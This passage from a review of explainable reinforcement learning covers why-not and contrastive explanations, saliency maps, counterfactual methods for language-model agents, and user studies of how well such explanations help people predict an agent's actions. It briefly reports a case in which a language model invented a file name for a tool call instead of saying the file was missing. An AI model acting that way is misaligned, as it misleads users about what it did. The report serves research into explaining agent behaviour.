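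*D'BEAST* (2026), a method for driving agents, replays a fixed training log exactly, except that it leaves out either a whole update or only the penalty in it, without changing the later data. Researchers can then trace a decision to bad experiences such as collisions. Applied to the vacuum cleaner, the method could show whether the 30% threshold came from a few occasions when the battery died in the hall, provided the developers had kept the complete log.

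Tracing a habit to particular experiences is still unreliable, at least for language models. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to plant a behaviour with a known cause in a small language model. Ranking the training steps by the size of their updates, without looking at the behaviour, found the responsible steps at 4.2 to 4.5 times the rate expected by chance. In two of three training runs, this matched or beat the best method designed for the purpose. A plausible list of responsible experiences may therefore be little more than a list of the largest updates. For a deliberate choice like StackBot's caution, the developers' notes would be more reliable and take less work to use.

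### Agents that see images

When an agent's features are pixels, a rule about one of them may suggest a cause that has nothing to do with the objects in the picture. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2025) presents VisionMask, which instead draws a *saliency map* for each action, marking the parts of the image that count towards it. A separate network learns to draw the maps by covering parts of the image and running the agent on the rest. Its training rewards four properties:

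- The area marked for the chosen action is enough to make the agent choose it.
- The areas marked for other actions steer the agent away from the chosen one.
- The area outside a map leaves the agent with no preference.
- The marked areas are small.

The researchers tested VisionMask on Super Mario Bros., three Atari games, a driving simulator and the 3D game VizDoom. When the agents saw only the area VisionMask had marked for their chosen action, they chose the same action in 88% to almost 100% of cases, depending on the task.

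A user who asks why Mario ran instead of jumping could compare the maps for the two actions. But the map for jumping is weaker evidence than the map for running, because the training only requires the area it marks to steer the agent away from running, not to make it jump. A map also doesn't show what about the marked area mattered. If it marks an enemy, the user can't tell whether the enemy's distance, speed or type influenced the agent.

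Erasing a marked object and running the agent again gives a clearer answer, and the paper includes examples of this. If Mario stops jumping when an enemy is erased, the edited image serves as a foil state. But the game might never produce that image, which raises the same doubts as any other unreachable state.

### Language-model agents

The state of a language-model agent is a text that may include instructions, a conversation and the results of earlier actions. The agent's next action can be almost any string of words, so there is no short list of actions to pick a foil from.

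*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should compare such actions by their meaning. In its example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene the agent meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. A method that compares only the words would treat these as the same action. The paper's method first classifies the original choice as cautious, then makes the cautious options more likely in the new scene. In tests on text games, short biographies and Reddit comments, it kept the meaning of the original action better than a word-by-word method did. It predicts what an agent would do in a given situation, so it doesn't find the situation in which the agent would take the foil action.

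*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) introduced CHIVE, the closest equivalent to searching for a foil state. In CHIVE, one language model investigates another by editing its prompt and checking whether its behaviour changes. The second model answers each version of the prompt many times, because its answers vary. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

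In one case that fits a why-not question well, a model invented a file name for a tool call instead of pointing out that the file was missing. An instruction to reply with no other text caused this. Without it, the model reported the missing file.

An investigation involves 5 to 15 such experiments and costs about $1 to $2. The investigator chooses the edits by its own judgement, so a smaller edit might also change the behaviour. Only about 9% of the prompts in the main collection came from agents' work, and the rest were mostly ordinary conversations. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the written explanations are probably partly wrong, so they rely only on the measured results of the edits.

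In tests, none of three tools that read a model's internal activity helped another model predict the effect of an edit. The tools often picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them.

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) addresses the narrower question of why an agent answers directly instead of using a tool such as a web search. The researchers found that the decision passes through the same single direction in the model's internal activity across prompts. This shows how the model makes the choice, but a user would still need to know what in the request led to it.

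*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) presents a method for estimating what the consequences of an agent's actions would have been if the user had phrased the request differently. The method returns a set of possible outcomes that is guaranteed to contain the true one with high probability. They tested it on an agent that controls a wireless network.

None of these methods produces a pair of rules. CHIVE's explanations come closest, because they can describe which prompts lead to a behaviour and which don't. In the misstated range case, the error was triggered by names that suggest a range and mostly prevented by neutral names.

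### When the rules are enough

A user who wants to find a faulty condition may not need any of these additions. Suppose the delivery robot loses track of its charger and records the distance as −1. It sets off to deliver, and its operator asks why it didn't recharge. The answer is that the charger was −1 km away and the robot would have recharged if the distance had been at least 3 km. The operator can immediately see from the impossible distance what to repair. The robot's Q-values could even be misleading, because a robot that treats −1 as a very short distance would give delivering a high Q-value.

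Rules also predict an agent's actions well. In tests by Madumal and colleagues, the limited surrogate tree predicted the agent's next action better than the causal equations in all six tasks. Its lead over the best version of the equations ranged from less than 1 percentage point in LunarLander to 19 in MountainCar. The comparison somewhat favours the tree because it learned to predict actions directly, while the researchers had to derive predictions from the equations with a rule of thumb.

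Karvonen and colleagues similarly judge explanations by whether they help someone predict what a model will do when its input changes. The researchers deliberately leave out the model's internal workings and the training behind the behaviour. By this standard, a correct threshold is already a good explanation.

A comparison of rules doesn't show what the other action would lead to, which a user deciding whether to overrule the agent also needs to know. If the agent's Q-values are reliable, the system can at least show whether the decision was close.

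## Testing whether the answers help people

A why-not answer can name the right rule without helping the person who asked predict what the agent will do next. Only an experiment can show whether the answers help, and many researchers never run one. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) cites a review that found that only one in three studies of counterfactual explanation included tests with users, and that those tests often had limited statistical power.

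### What to measure

Suppose the owner of the robot vacuum cleaner learns that the robot would have carried on cleaning with its battery at 30% or more. An experimenter could check what the owner got from this answer in several ways:

- Show the owner a new state, such as a battery at 32%, and ask what the robot will do.
- Give the owner a log of the robot's decisions and ask which ones look like faults.
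- Time how long the owner takes to read the answer or to make a prediction.
- Ask the owner to rate how clear or complete the answer was.
- Ask how far the owner trusts the robot, or record when the owner steps in to overrule it.

Asking people to predict the agent's actions is the most direct test, because a rule states what the agent does under certain conditions. The test needs a comparison group that gets no answers, since people may predict well from common sense. For example, most people would guess that a robot with a low battery goes to its dock.

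Ratings are easier to collect, but they measure how people feel about an answer. An owner who hears that the robot went back "because the battery was at 26%" may find this clear and still not know what it would do at 29% or 31%. The answer doesn't show the owner that anything is missing, so the owner has no reason to give it a low rating.

Trust is harder to interpret, because more trust is good only if the agent deserves it. For example, learning about StackBot's probably wasteful habit should have made Gary trust the robot less. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) point out that people tend to accept a system's output more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining that explanation.

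### The PolicyExplainer study

Mishra and colleagues tested PolicyExplainer on ten computer science graduate students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning. They compared the tool with a plain interface they had built around Hayes and Shah's text-based method. Every student used both interfaces, and the researchers varied which came first.

With each interface, a student read nine answers about Taxi, three each for "why", "why not" and "when" questions. For each answer, the clock stopped when the student told the experimenter they understood it.

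| Question | Average time with PolicyExplainer | Average time with text |
|---|---|---|
| Why | 39.7 seconds | 97.8 seconds |
| Why not | 58.5 seconds | 86.9 seconds |
| When | 56.2 seconds | 55.8 seconds |

The times for text are unreliable because students often gave up on an answer. One said the text took too much mental effort. If the averages leave out the abandoned trials, as the paper seems to imply, they omit the hardest cases, and the text did worse than the table shows. The times also measure how soon students felt they understood. Nobody asked them to predict the taxi's next move, so a student who misread the flowchart in 20 seconds would have counted as a fast success.

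On a seven-point scale, all ten students gave PolicyExplainer a 6 or a 7 for ease of understanding, ease of processing and increasing their trust in the agent. They rated the text much lower, and for ease of understanding, every rating of the text was below every rating of PolicyExplainer. Even with only ten people, this is strong evidence of a preference for PolicyExplainer.

Afterwards the students had ten minutes to explore all three tasks in the role of a supervisor who had to report anything unexpected. All ten found StackBot the most interesting, and one specifically mentioned that the why-not question was useful there. This exercise came close to testing whether students could find faults, but the paper doesn't report how many worked out that the robot never holds two boxes.

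Three researchers who study HIV and vaccines also tried the system over several weeks, mostly on the HIV task. A visualization expert operated it while they decided what to look at. All three found it easier to use than the text interface, and two thought that asking questions helped them consider other treatments. One suggested that the agent should adapt when a doctor disagrees with it, and another wanted confidence values instead of Q-values. This is useful feedback from relevant users, but they didn't have to spot a bad recommendation, which is what a doctor would need the system for.

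It's unclear which part of PolicyExplainer led to the high ratings. The two interfaces differed both in how they produced answers and in how they presented them. Students using PolicyExplainer could also look at its other panels, and all ten said the pictures of states and of the agent's route helped them check the answers. A fairer test of the drawings would show the same two rules once as a flowchart and once as text.

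The study provides no evidence about the choice of foil state, because every why-not answer in PolicyExplainer used the nearest state by Euclidean distance. If the system had used the tenth-nearest state instead, the flowcharts would have looked much the same, and the students might have rated them just as highly.

### Studies that asked people to predict

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* tested how well 90 people recruited online could predict an agent's actions. Its explanations combine conditions from a surrogate tree with the agent's goal and the later action that the current one makes possible. Each person went through three scenarios built in StarCraft II, one without explanations, one with explanations from a causal model alone, and one with the full distal explanations. People could ask as many "why" and "why not" questions as they liked. They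 then watched four new clips per scenario and chose the agent's next action from three options or answered "I don't know".

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal explanation | Distal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy an enemy base | 38% correct | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build something together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

In every scenario, people did clearly better with distal explanations than with no explanation. In the first scenario, people given no explanation did little better than if they had picked among the three actions at random. The advantage of distal explanations over causal explanations was statistically clear only in the third scenario.

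The question in that scenario was also different. People had to say what they themselves should do next to help the agent, and an explanation that names the later action may come close to stating the answer. The researchers call for further work on why the gain was so large there. Since people saw the tree's conditions and the later action together, we can't tell how much the conditions contributed. PolicyExplainer's answers contain no later action, so its users might gain less.

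Boggess and colleagues ran a larger study, with 116 people, of their answers about teams of rescue robots. Each person answered six questions using filtered answers and six using unfiltered ones, which follow Hayes and Shah's method more closely. People scored an average of 5.2 out of 6 with filtering and 2.3 without.

The why-not questions in this study are a good model for other studies. Participants saw a map on which two robots did not remove an obstacle, read why, and then predicted whether the robots would remove the obstacle on a second map. To answer correctly, they had to apply the reason to a new state, which is the main thing a why-not answer should help people do.

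The low score of the unfiltered answers is a weak benchmark. The sample questions about "when" and "why not" had two options each, and those about "what" had six. If all twelve questions followed this pattern, guessing would score about 2.3 out of 6 on average. The unfiltered answers also often left out a fact people needed, that a task requires two robots. The study shows that including such facts matters a great deal, but it doesn't show how much a contrast adds to an answer that is already complete.

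A follow-up, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026), tested answers about robots that each act on their own limited view. Such robots may finish tasks in a different order each time, so the answers list which conditions must hold and which might. The study had only 21 participants and scored the three kinds of question separately. The new answers did better than the older method's on all three, with the largest gap on "why not" questions, and people took no longer to use them despite the extra detail.

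### When a contrast makes more work

*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared contrastive explanations with a much stronger alternative, a complete description of the agent's policy. People predicted the agent's moves in a maze of 20 by 20 squares while looking at a decision tree that described its policy. In the complete version, every path through the tree ended in a move. In the contrastive version, some paths ended in "same as Alice" instead. Alice was another player whose simple policy people had memorised beforehand: go up in one half of the maze, go down in the other, and stay put if something is in the way.

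The researchers used small trees with four or five leaves and large ones with nine or ten, in every combination. They told people to prioritize accuracy over speed. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the versions, so the main results are about time and perceived difficulty.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster | Rated easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No clear difference | Complete |
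| Small | Large | Complete | Complete |
| Large | Small | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Large | Large | Complete | No clear difference |

The contrastive tree never performed best, even when it was half the size. A likely reason is that people also had to recall what Alice would do and work out her move. Forgetting Alice's policy wasn't the problem, since 98% of people answered a question about it correctly halfway through.

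The result may not carry over fully to why-not answers. A person who asks why a robot didn't recharge already has that foil in mind and doesn't need to memorise one. The contrastive trees also described a whole policy rather than the difference between two states. Still, PolicyExplainer's flowchart gives users two rules to read and compare. Narayanan and colleagues' finding is a reason to do the comparison for them and state only the conditions that the actual state fails. It also suggests that showing the whole tree may be better for a policy as small as the delivery robot's, which has three rules.

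Of the 87 participants, the researchers excluded 36 who couldn't answer the practice questions within two tries. Those who remained were comfortable reading decision trees, so the results may not apply to the many users of a household robot who won't be.

### Reading a rule and remembering it

The 2021 study by van der Waa and colleagues comes closest to directly testing rules against nearby cases. It concerned a system that advises people with diabetes on managing their condition. One version explained its advice with a rule that gave the threshold at which the advice would change, and the other with past situations in which the same advice had turned out right or wrong. For the delivery robot, the first kind of explanation would be "it recharges when the charger is at least 3 km away", and the second would describe a day when it recharged with the charger 4 km away.

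In *Evaluating XAI*, people who saw rules were better at naming the factor that had decided the system's advice, but people did not learn to predict its next advice from either style of explanation. This result is awkward for why-not answers because someone can correctly name the distance to the charger as the deciding factor and still not know what the robot will do next.

A possible explanation is that people understand a rule while they read it and then forget the details. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people predicted a model's output, sometimes with the explanation in front of them and sometimes without it. Seeing the explanation helped significantly when it gave rules, but not when it gave weights, which state how much each feature counts towards the output. On data about mushrooms, people who could see their explanation were right in 78.7% of cases with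 rules and 65.6% with weights. On data about wine, people who could not see their explanation did better if they had learned from weights.

An operator who can call up a why-not answer whenever the robot does something odd needs to perform well with the answer on the screen, but a driver who must anticipate a car's next move has to rely on memory. Experimenters should decide which of these situations they care about, or test both.

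### Close cases against plausible ones

One experiment varied how the system chooses the comparison case, although it isn't about an agent. Kuhl and colleagues had people play a game in which they fed a pack of aliens up to six leaves from each of five plants. The pack grew faster the more leaves of plant 2 it got, but only if the player also picked one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5. The players didn't know this rule. After every second one of the twelve rounds, the game showed them what they could have chosen to get a better result.

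One group saw the closest better choice, while the other saw the closest better choice among the examples used to train the game's model. Kuhl and colleagues call the second kind of feedback plausible because it uses only combinations that occur in the training data. They left gaps in that data so that the two kinds would differ.

The researchers expected plausible feedback to work better because it would give players a truer picture of the data. Instead, among the 74 people whose data passed quality checks, those who saw the closest choices had clearly larger packs in the last two rounds. The groups' averages over the whole game didn't differ significantly, and the researchers want a larger study to confirm the effect.

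The setup is similar to the choice between two ways of finding a foil state. The plausible group got its comparisons from a stored list with gaps, which is how PolicyExplainer finds foil states in the HIV task. The closest group got the comparisons a program would find by computing the nearest point in a tree. So there is some evidence that people learn more when a system fills the gaps in its list.

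The study is weaker evidence about ruling out impossible states, because in an invented world no combination of leaves seems stranger than another. A doctor might dismiss a comparison with a patient who couldn't exist. Kuhl and colleagues also measured every feature in leaves, so the game avoided the problem that different units cause for Euclidean distance.

### Why the results disagree

Contrastive answers did very well in the studies of robot teams and poorly in the maze. Much of this difference comes from what the researchers compared them with. An answer that contains the needed facts will do better than one that lacks them, whether or not it is contrastive. In the maze, both trees contained all the facts and differed only in how much effort they took to read.

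The tasks also differed in how much people had to remember. In the robot team and maze studies, participants had the explanation in front of them when they answered. In the StarCraft scenarios, participants had to apply what they had learned to new clips. The diabetes study found no improvement in prediction, even though its rules stated the threshold.

The studies disagree about ratings, too. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, relied on them almost entirely. They showed 100 people robot routes on three maps with seven kinds of explanation, and asked them to rate how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it. Giving a reason for a move, such as that it led to the shortest route, raised both ratings. Mentioning only the moves that made a real difference to the route saved time but lowered both. Chen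 and colleagues suspect that people trusted a full list of moves more because it seemed to offer more support, although it didn't. The participants didn't have to predict anything, so the shorter explanations may have taught them just as much.

Where researchers collected both scores and ratings, the two often moved separately.

| Comparison | Scores | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Distal against causal explanations, building together | 81% against 50% | Higher on all four scales |
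| Distal against causal explanations, rescue | 80% against 71%, not significant | No clear difference |
| Robot teams: filtered against unfiltered answers | 5.2 against 2.3 out of 6 | Higher on all seven scales |
| Robot teams: chart of the robots' plan against an animation | 1.8 against 0.9 out of 2 | Higher on one of seven scales |
| Follow-up: new against older summaries of plans | 4.25 against 3.1 out of 6 | Higher on one of seven scales |
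| Closest against plausible choices in the alien game | Larger packs in the last two rounds | No difference |

People answered only half as many questions correctly with the animation as with the chart, yet they rated the two about equally on most scales. Boggess and colleagues think people liked watching the robots move. In the follow-up's test of summaries, people knew their scores before they gave their ratings, and most ratings still didn't differ.

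Ratings seem to differ when one explanation is plainly unhelpful or tiresome to read, as Hayes and Shah's long sentences were for the computer science students. They are much less sensitive when both explanations are pleasant to use. Two why-not answers that differ only in their foil state would look almost identical, so ratings are unlikely to show which is better.

People's own accounts of what they have learned aren't a safe substitute either. In the alien game, the group with the larger packs was no better than the other group at saying which plants mattered. Both groups classified about three of the five plants correctly, while guessing would average two and a half.

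### A test that varies only the distance

None of these studies shows whether the measure of distance affects what people learn. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same questions about the same agent and changing only the distance measure used to pick the foil state.

A simple test could use the delivery robot, which recharges if its battery is under 35% or its charger is at least 3 km away. With whole percentages and whole kilometres, it delivers in 198 states, and a person could ask about any of them why it didn't recharge. One group would get answers based on PolicyExplainer's plain Euclidean distance, in percentage points and kilometres. The other group's answers would use the same distance after dividing each feature by its range.

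| Reason given | Plain distance | Divided by range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the charger | 192 states | 138 states |
| Battery | 3 states | 57 states |
| Tie | 3 states | 3 states |

With the plain distance, people would almost never hear about the battery. In 51 of the states, the first group would hear only about the charger and the second only about the battery. The experiment could run as follows:

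1. Disguise the features, for example as two gauges on an unfamiliar machine, so that nobody can use common sense about batteries.
2. Choose ten questions. Take three from the 51 states where the measures give different reasons, and seven from states where both give the charger as the reason.
3. Show both groups their answers in the same wording and layout, using a tree that matches the agent in every state. A third group sees the same ten states and actions without any answers.
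4. Ask everyone to predict the agent's action in new states that lie in pairs on either side of a threshold. A battery pair might be 33% and 37% with the charger 1 km away. A charger pair might be 2 km and 3 km with the battery at 60%.
5. Count a pair as correct only if both predictions are right.

The last two steps matter because predictions on one side of a threshold prove little. Someone who has heard only about the charger would expect a delivery at both 33% and 37% battery, and would get full marks on a test that included only 37%. If both predictions in a pair must be right, that person gets no credit for the battery, and someone who guesses by coin toss gets a quarter of the pairs right on average.

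The experimenters should use the same number of pairs for each threshold and report each threshold's results separately. If most of the pairs concerned the charger, the first group would have an advantage for reasons unrelated to the measure. I expect the second group to do better on the battery pairs, since only that group hears about the battery.

We do not yet know whether three answers about it are enough, or whether the mixture of reasons makes that group less accurate on the charger pairs.

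People should see half of the pairs while the answers are still visible and half after the answers are removed, since rules seem hard to remember. They could then take a short fault-finding test, using a log in which the machine breaks one of its own rules a few times. They should give any ratings before they learn their scores.

By the usual calculation, a study needs about 64 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups. Three groups would need 192 people, or about 260 if a quarter of the data fails the quality checks, as it did in the alien game. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) published the game's full code, models and data in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, so researchers wouldn't have to build such an experiment from scratch.

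The same design would work for other pairs of measures, such as distance between features and the number of actions needed to reach a state. Some measures also change how many conditions an answer contains. In those cases, the experimenters should record the length of each answer, since people may learn more from one measure's answers simply because they are shorter.
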